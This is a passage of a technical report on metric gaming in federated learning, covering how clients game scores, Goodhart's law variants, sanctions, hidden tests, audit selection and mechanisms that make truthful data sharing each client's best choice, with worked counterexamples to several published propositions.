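# Metric gaming in federated and collaborative learning: how honest and gaming participants are modelled

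## Federated learning, Goodhart's law and four kinds of participant

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a shared model. In many arrangements the server also scores the clients and rewards them by score, with money, rank or access to the finished model. A client that raises its score without making the model more useful is gaming the metric. To study this problem, researchers have to specify how honest and gaming clients behave and how much of that behaviour the server can observe.

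This report uses M for the metric, the score that the server can observe and on which rewards, ranks or sanctions depend. It uses W for welfare, which is how well the model does what people want it for. Usually nobody observes W in full. If hospitals train a diagnostic model together, M might be accuracy on a few thousand test images, while W is the quality of diagnosis for the hospitals' actual patients, including those with rare conditions.

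### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced federated learning at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They wanted to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without uploading any of it. In each round of training, the server picks some clients and sends them the current model, a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client adjusts those numbers in small steps to reduce the model's errors on its own data, then sends back the adjusted model or, equivalently, the change (the "update").

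The server then averages. In the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues call Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, a client's weight is its share of the training data:

new model = Σ (n_k / n) × (model returned by client k)

Here n_k is the number of examples that client k holds and n is the total. Three hospitals with 600, 300 and 100 records get weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. The server broadcasts the average and the next round begins.

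The weights depend on numbers the clients report themselves. *Federated Learning* (2021), a survey from the field of signal processing, points out that an unreliable client can report a false dataset size and so change how the server treats its update. In the example above, if the smallest hospital claims 1,000 records instead of 100, its weight rises from 10% to about 53%.

The server receives updates and can compute scores from them, but it does not see the clients' records and can't tell whether a client trained for six hours or not at all. Some systems limit what the server sees even further with secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that gives it only the sum of the updates.

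*Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) describes a server that evaluates participants' contributions alongside the averaging step and rewards them with money or reputation. One example payment rule, for a system without a central server, divides 100 tokens among participants whose updates improved validation accuracy (the share of correct answers on data set aside for testing) by at least 2%. This rule pays clients for improving validation accuracy, whether or not patients or phone users benefit.

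Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, build the whole arrangement into a game. In their version of the round:

1. The server broadcasts the model.
2. Each client decides whether to take part and how to train.
3. It computes an update.
4. It reports an update, which may or may not be the one it computed.
5. The server aggregates and evaluates.
6. The server pays, audits and punishes.

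The obvious place for a client to cheat is between steps 3 and 4, but it can also game the metric at step 2. It can train only on the records that resemble the public test, then truthfully report the resulting update.

### A few organisations or millions of phones

How much of this matters depends on who the clients are. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or other devices, and there could be up to ten billion of them. A typical round uses 50 to 5,000, and each device will probably take part only once. The server cannot address a particular device. In cross-silo learning, the clients are organisations such as banks or hospitals, typically 2 to 100 of them. Each has a name, is nearly always available, and can carry information from one round to the next.

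Other surveys make much the same distinction. Huang, Huang and Liu (2022), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, say there are usually at most a hundred organisations. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) adds that a single phone may hold much less data than an organisation. Real medical federations are smaller. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, counts between two and six institutions in each of the seven healthcare datasets in FLamby, a standard benchmark collection.

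The difference matters for gaming because the server can pay a client by its record, or fine it for last month's conduct, only if it can recognise that client. A client that plans ahead must also expect to take part again. Kim and colleagues therefore set their model in the cross-silo setting. Cross-silo clients may also be business competitors, and Avent and colleagues note the concern that a firm contributing good data may be improving a model for a rival that contributes little and receives the same model.

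### Goodhart's law

The problem with paying by score is older than machine learning. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed "statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Marilyn Strathern's paraphrase. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, writes that the social scientist Donald Campbell probably found the idea first, and gives the example of a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, so she starts to award marks for the number of questions. Her students will ask more questions and quite possibly learn less.

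In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argue that the law covers at least four mechanisms. The federated learning examples below are illustrative and do not come from their paper.

The regressional variant arises from noise alone. If a score M equals usefulness W plus random error, selecting for high M selects for both high W and lucky errors. A server that rewards the update with the best score on a small test set is therefore partly rewarding luck. If usefulness and luck are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an update that scores ten points above average is expected to be only five points more useful than average.

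Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system beyond the range where anyone checked the metric. Accuracy on the shared test may closely track accuracy on patients among early, mediocre models, but after hundreds of rounds of tuning against that test, the last gains may come from quirks of the test images.

In the causal variant, an operator acts on a correlation and thereby breaks it. Suppose the operator sees that hospitals that join every round send better updates, and so makes attendance compulsory. If good attendance and good updates both came from well-staffed data departments, the rule will raise attendance without improving the updates.

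The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish an agent that exploits the metric for goals it already had from one whose goals the incentive has changed. They call the latter a cobra effect, after the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. In their notation, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. This closely describes a client that is paid for accuracy on a public test and so collects examples resembling the test questions while neglecting the rest of its data.

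Only the adversarial variant requires a gaming client. The other three can make M and W diverge even when everyone in the federation is honest, so a high score with disappointing results is not by itself evidence of cheating. A model of gaming therefore has to compare a client's behaviour with a stated baseline in which the client acts differently but the noise and the test set stay the same.

How far the metric departs from the goal depends on how the discrepancy between them is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple model, in which the metric equals the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy is bell-shaped, the law is weak, and a higher M still indicates a higher W, though by less than the scores suggest. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher M goes with a lower W among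 the highest scores. A federation in which most scores are slightly off but a few clients can inflate theirs enormously looks more like the second case. Assuming the weak form of the law for a paid metric is unsafe without checking how the discrepancy is distributed.

### Honest clients, free-riders, gaming clients and saboteurs

Four kinds of participant turn up in this literature, sometimes under shared names.

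| Participant | Aim | Effect on the metric | Effect on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest client | A good model, and whatever reward comes with it | Usually up; may be flat or down if its data are unusual | Usually up |
| Free-rider | The model or the reward at little or no cost | Little change | Lower than if it had contributed |
| Gaming client | A higher score | Up | Flat or down |
| Saboteur | A model that fails, in general or on chosen cases | Usually down, unless the attack is hidden | Down |

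An honest client trains on all its data and reports the result truthfully. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya would call such a client obedient, as opposed to rational clients, which depart from the protocol when doing so benefits them. A rational client will also behave honestly if honesty benefits it most, so they may be too quick to regard plain obedience as unrealistic in real distributed systems.

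Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, introduced the free-rider as a client with no local data that fabricates updates to collect the reward. A later survey, *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), adds selfish free-riders, which have data and computing power but withhold them. The simplest technique is to send the server's own model back. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, showed that simple countermeasures detect this, then studied free-riders that disguise themselves by adding random changes to the model. They also proved that, under the conditions they assumed, training still converges to the model the fair participants would have reached.

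In FedAvg, this is because when a client with weight p returns the model unchanged, the average still moves in the direction the other clients chose, but only (1 − p) times as far. A free-rider with a tenth of the weight shortens each step by a tenth. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya say that free-riders nonetheless degrade the global model. Both claims can be true, because the model can converge and still lack what it would have learned from a selfish free-rider's data.

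Kim and colleagues define gaming, roughly, as a change in behaviour that raises the metric while welfare stays level or falls. If the metric tracked welfare perfectly, a client that raised it would also raise welfare. A gaming client differs from a free-rider because it may work hard and use real data, and from a saboteur because it does not intend to harm the model.

These labels describe conduct, and one hospital can fit several of them in a year. The conclusions a model can support depend a good deal on whether clients can switch types or have their type fixed at the start.

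### Why outlier filters may miss gaming

Most technical defences in federated learning are designed to stop saboteurs. A Byzantine client is one that may send the server anything, whether from malice or because its scanner is miscalibrated. A plain average offers no protection against such a client. Suppose five equally weighted clients propose changes to a single parameter. Four propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a saboteur proposes −50. The average is −9.2, which wrecks the model, while the median is 1.0.

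Robust aggregation builds on that observation. Some rules take the median of each parameter, others trim the extremes before averaging, and one called Krum picks the update closest to its neighbours. All of them treat an update that is far from the others as suspect. Many also need the operator to estimate how many bad clients there are, and *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that this number is usually unknown in practice.

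If a gaming client that proposes 1.1 takes the saboteur's place, no filter of this kind will reject its update, and none should on that evidence. A neural network can have millions of parameters, and small shifts in many of them, each within the ordinary spread, can add up to a better score on a known test. Malkani describes a similar method for saboteurs, an attack named A Little Is Enough, which hides each change within the natural variation among honest hospitals. Robust aggregation is still useful against gamers because it limits how far any one client can move the model. But if the server scores and pays for each update separately, it can pay a gaming client in full for an update that barely affected the median.

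The filters can also discount honest participants. Malkani, in a single-author preprint, tested eight aggregation rules on three medical datasets, each split by the hospital or region the records came from. When every client had equal weight, several of the outlier-resistant rules discounted whichever honest participant sent the most atypical updates. In the heart-disease data, this was the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, with 6% of the records, but in the cancer and skin-image data the rules tended to discount larger contributors. A filter can therefore discount an honest client with unusual patients more than a gaming client with a well-chosen update, even though the shared model may lack data on just such patients.

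Weighting by data size brings back the problem of self-reported numbers. One centre in the skin-image data holds 53.4% of the training images, and Malkani found that a size-weighted median therefore equals that centre's value. The small hospital that claimed 1,000 records would determine the median in the same way, without owning the data.

Checks for free-riding have a related weakness. The 2025 security survey describes audits that compare each client's past updates with the improvement they brought and reduce the weight of clients that add nothing. This is a sensible defence against a client that returns the model unchanged, but if the audit measures improvement by the metric, a client that games the metric will score highly.

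### What kinds of evidence exist

Claims about gaming rest on four kinds of evidence. Proofs establish what follows from stated assumptions about clients and payments. Simulations, in the narrow sense, compute the metric (M) and welfare (W) from equations without training a model, so the researcher decides in advance how much gaming changes each. Training experiments train a real model on real data split among artificial clients. The researcher still scripts who games and how, but the gap between M and W results from the training. Kim and colleagues offer these three kinds of evidence, and their training experiment uses Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of small pictures of clothing.

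Observation of deployed systems is the scarcest kind of evidence, at least in federated learning proper. Avent and colleagues remarked in 2019 that most researchers in the field would not run production systems or have access to large fleets of real devices, and they asked researchers to say which features of the real setting a simulation captures. This matters for gaming because simulations leave out people with something to gain, and only they can show which tricks they would choose.

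## What has been proved about sanctions and hidden tests

A server that cannot inspect its clients' data can make gaming unprofitable mainly by punishing clients that its audits catch and by basing part of the paid score on tests that clients do not see. Kim and colleagues offer proofs about both methods and about how to spend a limited audit budget. Their basic calculation of how large a sanction must be is sound when clients choose among a few fixed options, but small counterexamples show that three of their more general propositions are false as stated.

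### How large a sanction has to be

In their model, a client's payoff is

payoff = V − α × D

V is the client's reward minus its costs, such as computing time. D is its exposure, the expected rate at which audits record violations against it. The operator sets the sanction strength α, which turns exposure into a penalty. An honest client can have some exposure because audits sometimes record violations by mistake.

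Gaming stops paying once the extra penalty matches the extra reward. The sanction that achieves this is

α = (extra reward from gaming) / (extra exposure from gaming)

Suppose a client earns 1 by training honestly and 1.2 by gaming, and gaming raises its exposure by 0.5. (These numbers are not from the paper.) The threshold is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. If gaming also saves the client 0.1 in computing costs, the threshold rises to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

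At exactly the threshold, the client is indifferent between honesty and gaming, so a prudent operator goes a little above it. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) applies the same caution to false claims for benefits and credit by assuming that claimants settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor. Under this assumption, a best audit policy may not exist. The agency can get as close as it likes to the ideal, but at the ideal rate itself, indifferent claimants make the choice that is worse for the agency.

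The same calculation appears in work on strategic classification, which studies how people respond when an algorithm makes decisions about them and they can alter what it sees. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, consider an agency that gives a benefit worth 1 to everyone whose score passes a threshold. The score depends partly on what applicants report about themselves. If an audit catches an applicant lying, the applicant loses the benefit and pays a fine c. For someone who would not otherwise qualify, lying brings an expected gain of

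1 − (1 + c) × (probability of an audit)

With a fine of 3, an audit probability of one in four removes the gain.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, compare faking with an honest way of reaching the same score. In their example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake an asset statement at a cost of 0.2, and loses 2 if caught. Faking saves 0.4, so a 20% chance of being caught is enough to make the applicant earn the credential instead. They add that if the honest route costs more than the loan is worth to the applicant, an applicant who is deterred from faking drops out. A hospital that can't afford to train on all its data would likewise leave the federation rather than start doing so.

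### When audits catch honest clients as often as gamers

The formula divides by the difference in exposure, so the effect of sanctions depends on how well audits separate gaming from honest work. If gaming and honest clients are equally exposed, every sanction takes the same amount from each, and gaming stays 0.2 ahead however large α becomes. If honest clients are more exposed, raising α makes gaming more attractive. That could happen if the server audits clients whose updates look unusual, since a hospital with unusual patients may stand out more than a careful gamer.

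If honest work and gaming differ only slightly in exposure, the threshold is finite but the sanction may still be unusable. Suppose honest work has an exposure of 0.50 and gaming 0.55. The threshold is then 0.2 / 0.05 = 4. At that level, the honest client's expected penalty is 2 on a reward of 1, so it would do better to leave.

Estornell and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their audits always detect a lie and never flag an honest person. A federated server often has no comparable audit. A client that games by choosing which records to train on has made no false statement for an audit to find, so the server would need evidence about which records the client left out.

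Privacy protection can make such evidence harder to get. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models an audit service that adds random noise to the statistics it publishes, to protect the people in the data, while the developer under audit adapts to what the service can observe. This adaptation can make the auditor's blind spots worse or better than if the developer did not react. In a symmetric case with two statistics, it makes them strictly worse.

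Kim and colleagues recognise that separating the two kinds of behaviour is the hard part. They assume that for every harmful form of gaming, the client has some alternative with lower exposure. If a client has only a few possible actions, this assumption guarantees that a finite sanction stops gaming. They also claim this guarantee for continuous choices, but it can fail in that case.

Suppose a client chooses an intensity of gaming g between 0 and 1. Its extra reward is g, but its exposure to the sanction is g², because auditors rarely notice small distortions. If the sanction has size α, the client maximises g − αg², so for any α above 0.5 its best intensity is 1/(2α). This is 10% at α = 5 and 1% at α = 50. Larger sanctions keep reducing gaming, but no finite sanction stops it entirely. In practice, an operator might be satisfied with 1%.

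Ebrahimi and Franceschetti derive a simple threshold by assuming that detection depends on which features an applicant fakes, not on how much the applicant fakes them. When they let detection depend on the size of the fake, an applicant can gain more by spreading it over several features than by concentrating it on one.

### Hidden tests

The other lever is to pay clients partly for results on tests they do not see. Let ρ be the public weight, the share of the paid score that comes from a public test:

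M = ρ × (public score) + (1 − ρ) × (hidden score)

In the example above, suppose the honest client scores 1 on both tests, while the gaming client scores 1.2 on the public test and 0 on the hidden one. The honest client earns 1 whatever the public test's weight ρ, and the gaming client earns 1.2ρ. Without any sanction, gaming earns less than honesty once ρ falls below 1/1.2, or about 0.83. More weight on the hidden test can also replace part of the sanction. At ρ = 0.9 the gaming client earns 1.08, so the sanction needed falls from 0.4 to 0.16.

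Assuming that the gaming client scores 0 on the hidden test favours the server, however, because a client that neglects rare cases may still do well on common ones. If it scores 0.9, the public weight has to fall below one third before gaming stops benefiting the client. If it scores 1, like the honest client, gaming benefits it at every public weight above zero.

Kim and colleagues generalise this result in Proposition 6.4, which states that lowering the public weight never raises what they call the manipulability index, provided that rewards rise with the metric M and that clients can change their hidden score only by changing welfare W. For each change that a single client could make to its behaviour, they divide the rise in M by the sum of the rise in W and a small constant, counting a fall in either M or W as zero. The index is the largest of these ratios, so a high value means that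 some client can raise M a great deal while barely improving W.

The proof in the appendix considers only changes in behaviour that leave welfare the same. The result is correct for these changes, so halving the public weight halves the gain from studying for the public test. It also holds for changes that reduce welfare, as long as hidden scores fall too. But the index takes the largest ratio over all changes, including those that improve welfare, and these can reverse the result.

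Suppose the only change a hospital can make is to correct the labels on its scans of a rare disease. This raises both W and the hidden score by 1, but the public score stays the same because the public test contains no such scans. With a public weight of 1, the paid score does not change and the index is 0. With a public weight of 0.5, the paid score rises by 0.5 and the index is about 0.5. The index is higher in the second version, although nobody could game either version and the second rewards useful work.

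This flaw is easy to fix by restricting the proposition to changes that do not improve welfare. Where pure gaming is possible, it usually determines the index anyway, because dividing by a tiny constant gives a very large ratio.

The premise about hidden scores is the more serious weakness. If the server draws its hidden questions from the same narrow pool as the public ones, practising for the public test raises both scores. Clients may also be able to work out their hidden scores. Suppose the server announces a public weight of 0.6 and tells a client that it scored 0.90 on the public test and 0.86 overall. The public test contributes 0.54 to the overall score, leaving 0.32, which the client can divide by the hidden weight of 0.4 to get a hidden score of 0.80. Over many rounds, it can try small changes and keep those that raise its hidden score, without ever seeing a hidden question.

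Kim and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leakage and list ways to reveal less, such as publishing score bands or delaying results. Honest clients would then also learn less about how to improve. In the paper's simulations, lowering the public weight narrowed the gap between M and W but also reduced W.

### Whether sanctions drive out useful cooperation

Das and colleagues prove that larger penalties can only help the auditor and social welfare, which is reasonable because their model penalizes only people who misreport. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that when audits can also flag honest people, welfare peaks at the level of auditing that just deters gaming, and more auditing than that reduces welfare. They also find that a firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little auditing, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and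 more auditing.

Sanctions may also discourage clients in a federation from working together. Two hospitals might share information to calibrate their models, which helps patients but makes their updates look alike. The hospitals could then plausibly trigger the tests that Kim and colleagues propose for detecting collusion in pairs and groups of clients.

Their Proposition 4.17 concerns two sanction thresholds, both measured against a baseline in which clients neither game nor cooperate. Harmful gaming is no client's best choice above the first threshold, and no useful form of cooperation is worthwhile for its members above the second. They claim that both thresholds are finite and that the first never exceeds the second. If this were true, an operator could always look for a safe setting between the two.

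The following counterexample is not in the paper. Gaming raises M and lowers W, while cooperation raises W.

| Choice | Reward | Exposure | Payoff at α = 1 | Stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Gaming | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | α = 2 |
| Cooperation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | α = 0.5 |

All the stated assumptions hold, but the sanction drives out cooperation at 0.5 and does not deter gaming until it reaches 2. No setting therefore deters gaming while leaving cooperation worthwhile.

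The error is in the last step of the proof. Kim and colleagues note that a "(possibly empty)" range of sanctions deters gaming and preserves cooperation, but then argue as if the range could not be empty. In the appendix, they give another proof that also requires cooperation to carry no more exposure than gaming. The counterexample also meets this requirement, since 0.2 is less than 0.5.

A rising sanction first eliminates the behaviour with the lowest ratio of reward to exposure. In the example, gaming brings 2 units of reward per unit of exposure and cooperation brings only 0.5, so cooperation is eliminated first. The claimed order is guaranteed if at least one useful form of cooperation gives every partner at least as much extra reward per unit of extra exposure as the most tempting form of gaming.

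An operator can try to bring this about by letting partners register joint work in advance. If that reduced their exposure from 0.2 to 0.05, cooperation would survive up to α = 2, the same threshold as for gaming. Raising the partners' reward from 0.1 to 0.4 would have the same effect. If cooperation added no exposure, no sanction would discourage it. This contradicts the claim that both thresholds are finite, but the exception would not harm the operator.

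### Manipulability and the harm from gaming

Kim and colleagues measure the harm from gaming by the Price of Gaming (PoG), the share of welfare lost when some clients game, compared with a federation in which everyone is honest. If welfare falls from 1 to 0.9, the PoG is 10%. They state in Proposition 4.8 that if two policies have similar outcomes when everyone is honest, the one with the lower manipulability index also has a lower worst-case PoG, apart from an adjustment that vanishes under suitable smoothness conditions.

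The proof in the appendix first shows that the PoG is at most a constant times the index, so lowering the index lowers this limit. The final step, however, treats the old policy's limit as if it were that policy's actual PoG. This is a mistake, because the actual PoG can rise from 10% to 30% even when the limit falls from 50% to 40%.

A simple case shows how this could happen. Under the old policy, the public test never changes, and a hospital gains most by memorising the answers. Compared with honest participation, this raises M by 0.5 and lowers W from 1 to 0.9. The server then starts replacing the questions every month, so memorising no longer works. The best remaining trick is to drop rare cases from training, which raises M by 0.4 and lowers W from 1 to 0.7, again compared with honest participation. The index therefore falls by a fifth, while the PoG triples.

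The index misses the change because it counts every fall in welfare, slight or severe, as zero gain. The upper limit may still be useful, since an index close enough to zero would rule out large losses. But its derivation assumes that the welfare loss never exceeds a fixed multiple of the largest possible metric gain, and an operator would have to estimate that multiple before relying on the limit. The operator could compare two policies more safely by measuring the welfare loss under each.

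### Which clients to audit

Most operators can't audit every client, so Kim and colleagues suggest a greedy rule: audit the client whose audit would reduce gaming the most, then the client whose audit would add the most to that reduction, and so on until the budget runs out. A 1978 theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher guarantees that this rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reduction that the best choice of the same number of clients would achieve. Even the best choice may remove little gaming, so the guarantee doesn't mean that the rule removes 63% of it.

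The guarantee requires diminishing returns, meaning that an audit never adds more value after other audits than it would have added before them. Suppose six batches of purchased training images may be fraudulent, and auditing a hospital exposes every bad batch it used. Hospital A used batches 1 to 4, B used 1, 2 and 5, and C used 3, 4 and 6. If the server can audit two hospitals, the greedy rule picks A first because it covers four batches, and either of the others then adds only one. Auditing B and C would have covered all six batches, so the greedy rule's five are 83% of the best result, which is above the guarantee.

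Diminishing returns can fail when audits work only in combination. Suppose hospitals A and B run a joint fraud that does 10 units of harm, and an auditor can detect it only by comparing their records. Audits of C and D would each prevent 1 unit. With two audits, the greedy rule picks C and D, because auditing A or B alone reveals nothing, and it prevents 2 units of harm instead of 10.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that this problem arises naturally when someone has several ways to cheat. Their auditor divides its effort among types of claim, such as income and assets, rather than among people. An applicant who could fake either one gives up only when the auditor checks both well enough, so checking income becomes more valuable once the auditor also checks assets. With a fixed cap on total checking, finding the best allocation is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case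 quickly. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed percentage of the best result, so the 63% guarantee has no counterpart in their setting. If the auditor instead pays for each unit of checking, with no cap, and values only deterrence, the problem can again be solved efficiently.

A federated client can also have several ways to cheat, such as dropping rare cases or overstating the size of its dataset. If the operator checks only dataset sizes, the client may switch to dropping rare cases. Kim and colleagues assume diminishing returns and say that this assumption holds in standard models of deterrence. An operator would need to check whether it holds for the kinds of gaming possible in its own federation.

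The greedy rule is also predictable. Given the same estimates, it selects the same clients each time, so the rest can learn that they are safe. For the case where everyone above a threshold gets the benefit, Estornell and colleagues find that the best policy is instead to choose reports to audit at random, with equal probability, from all those that could be profitable lies. With 20 such reports and five audits, each report has a 25% chance of being audited. If the auditor concentrated on some kinds of report, lying in the others would become safer.

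Rewarding only the top-ranked clients makes the best audit policy harder to find. Estornell and colleagues prove that when the benefit goes to the k highest-scoring applicants, finding that policy is NP-hard, even with four applicants. Auditing B of the top k at random is a workable substitute. With a fine of c, the remaining incentive to lie exceeds the lowest achievable by at most 1 − (1 + c)B/k, or by nothing if that number is negative. For ten winners and two audits, the excess is at most 0.6 with a fine of 1 and zero with a fine of 4.

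Das and colleagues find that, under their assumptions, an auditor gains no advantage by looking at all the reports before deciding how often to check each kind. One assumption is that no single person can noticeably change the overall pattern of reports. This is plausible for a national benefits programme but much less so for a federation of five hospitals, where one client's report is a fifth of the total.

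## When honesty is a client's best choice

The sanction threshold comes from comparing a few options that a researcher specified in advance. Other researchers let clients decide how much data to collect, which records to work on and what to report, and assume only that each client chooses whatever benefits it most. No client in these models is honest or gaming by nature, and the same hospital may report truthfully under one payment rule and cheat under another. The designer therefore looks for a rule under which honesty is each client's best choice.

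### Paying for one task out of two

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Higher pay for the measured tasks makes them more attractive, so if the tasks compete for the same hours, the employee spends less time on the unmeasured ones. This is the usual worry about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores.

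Suppose a hospital has ten staff days a month to prepare data. If it spends x days on common conditions and y days on rare ones, its work is worth √x + √y, so each extra day on either adds less than the one before. Without payment, a hospital that cares about its patients splits the days evenly and produces work worth about 4.5. If the server pays 1/3 for each day spent on common conditions, because the public test covers only those, the hospital does best by spending nine days on them and one on rare conditions. Its test score goes up, but the value of its work falls to 4.

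Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an employer can't measure an important task, weak incentives or a fixed fee may work better than strong incentives for the tasks it can measure. In a federation, that would mean paying clients for taking part rather than for accuracy. But a flat fee works in this example only because the hospital wants good data anyway, and it would not stop free-riders.

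### When a score can reward real improvement

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when an evaluator who sees only scores can get people to improve rather than game the scores. The answer depends on what else those people could do with the same effort.

| One hour spent on | Public score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful labelling | +2 | +3 |
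| Memorising the public test | +5 | 0 |
| Buying scans that resemble the hidden test | 0 | +7 |

If labelling and memorising are the only options, labelling earns the client a larger reward as long as the hidden test has more than half the weight. Once the client can also buy scans, no weighting makes labelling the better choice. Half an hour of memorising and half an hour of buying scans together raise the public score by 2.5 and the hidden score by 3.5, and both gains are larger than those from an hour of labelling. Any rule that rewards higher scores will therefore favour these tricks over labelling.

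Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if people can improve their scores by moving effort from the intended work to something else, the evaluator cannot make the intended work their best choice. They also show that if any rule that rewards higher scores can make the intended work the best choice, a simple weighted sum of the scores can too. An operator is therefore better off looking for a test on which gaming scores badly than designing an elaborate scoring formula.

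Their agents know how effort turns into scores. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) adds agents who may not fully understand the scoring rule or what drives the features it uses. Such a client could misdirect its effort even under a well-designed rule.

### How much data clients will collect

In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) study how many records clients would choose to collect. All clients face the same learning problem. A client's payoff is the accuracy of the model it receives minus the cost of its records. A client working alone therefore collects records until the next one would cost more than it adds in accuracy.

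In ordinary federated learning, every client receives the model trained on everyone's data. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that in a Nash equilibrium, where no client gains by changing only its own choice, only the client with the lowest costs collects any data, and it collects no more than it would have alone. The others collect nothing because they already have as much data as they would pay for. If the problem is too expensive for any client to take on alone, nobody collects anything.

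The remedy, accuracy shaping, ties the quality of the model a client receives to the number of records it contributes. A client that contributes no more than it would have collected alone gets a model no better than its own data would produce. For each further record, the server improves the client's model by an amount worth slightly more than the record costs to collect, until the client has the full shared model.

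In an example with ten identical hospitals, each record has a cost of 0.001 and accuracy follows a simple version of the paper's formula, 0.95 − 2/√(number of records). Alone, each hospital would collect 100 records and reach 75% accuracy. Under ordinary sharing, the ten together still collect only 100 records. Under accuracy shaping, each contributes about 261 records and the shared model reaches 91% accuracy.

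The hospitals gain nothing over working alone. Their payoff is 0.65 in both cases, because collecting the extra records costs them as much as the extra accuracy is worth. The whole benefit goes to the people who use the model. Under ordinary sharing, a hospital that collected nothing would get 0.75, so most of the ten might well oppose the new rule.

Karimireddy and colleagues assume that all records are equally valuable and, in their main result, that the server can verify what records cost. They acknowledge that their mechanism does not stop clients from submitting fake records. Their clients give data to a server that trains the model. In federated training, the server instead sends clients the current model in every round, so a client that keeps its copy loses less if the final model it receives is poor.

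### Checking reports against each other

*Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) models clients that can invent data. The clients all want to estimate the same average, such as the average change in blood pressure after a treatment. Each client wants to keep its penalty low, where the penalty is its expected squared error plus what it spends on collecting data.

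Suppose there are 25 clinics, each reading costs 0.01, and readings vary around the true average with a variance of 100. A clinic working alone does best by collecting 100 readings, which gives it a penalty of 2. If all the clinics collect 20 readings each and pool them, each clinic's penalty falls to 0.4. But a clinic that collects nothing and uses the other clinics' 480 readings has a penalty of 0.21. If the server demands 20 readings from everyone, that clinic can submit 20 invented readings, receive the others' data and leave the invented readings out of its own estimate.

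Chen and colleagues therefore make the quality of the data a clinic gets back depend on what it reports:

1. The server gives the clinic 20 of the other clinics' readings unaltered.
2. It compares their average with the average of the clinic's own submission.
3. It adds random noise to the remaining 460 readings before handing them over. The variance of the noise is proportional to the square of the gap between the two averages.
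4. It tells the clinic how much noise it added, so that the clinic can give those readings less weight.

The average of 20 honest readings and the average of the comparison sample each have a variance of 5, so the squared gap between them is 10 on average. If the clinic takes two real readings and invents 18 more around them, the expected squared gap is at least 55, and the clinic receives the remaining data with more than five times as much added noise. A clinic could reduce the noise by taking more than 20 readings, but Chen and colleagues set the strength of the noise so that the improvement would not be worth the cost of the extra readings.

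They prove that collecting 20 readings and reporting them truthfully is a Nash equilibrium, and that no clinic does worse than it would alone. The total penalty is at most twice the lowest possible. In the example, it is at most 20, compared with 10 for ideal pooling and 50 if the clinics work separately. Some of this loss is unavoidable under the mechanism, because honest averages differ by chance and the server adds noise to honest clinics' data too.

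The proof requires that the server know the cost and variance of the readings, and that clients have no prior belief about the answer. A clinic with a prior belief does better by shifting its readings towards that belief. If its belief before collecting any data had a mean of about zero change and a variance of 5, its best submission would be each of its 20 readings halved. Most hospitals would have a prior belief like this from published trials.

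Comparing averages can also miss invented data. If half of all patients score 0 and half score 10, a client can match the average by submitting a column of fives. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) reports experiments in which methods based on averages did not carry over to data that are not bell-shaped. Its method builds on the Cramér-von Mises test, which compares whole distributions.

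Under all these guarantees, honesty is a client's best choice if the other clients are honest. Some auctions go further and make honesty a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, which Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya describe, a participant's payment depends on the cost it imposes on others, and the participant gains nothing by lying about its valuation.

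*Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that if every contributor has a dominant strategy, nobody collects any data. A dominant strategy has to be best whatever the others do, including when they collect nothing. In that case, the server has no genuine data to compare a contributor's report with, so collecting data would waste the contributor's money.

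### Honesty among competitors

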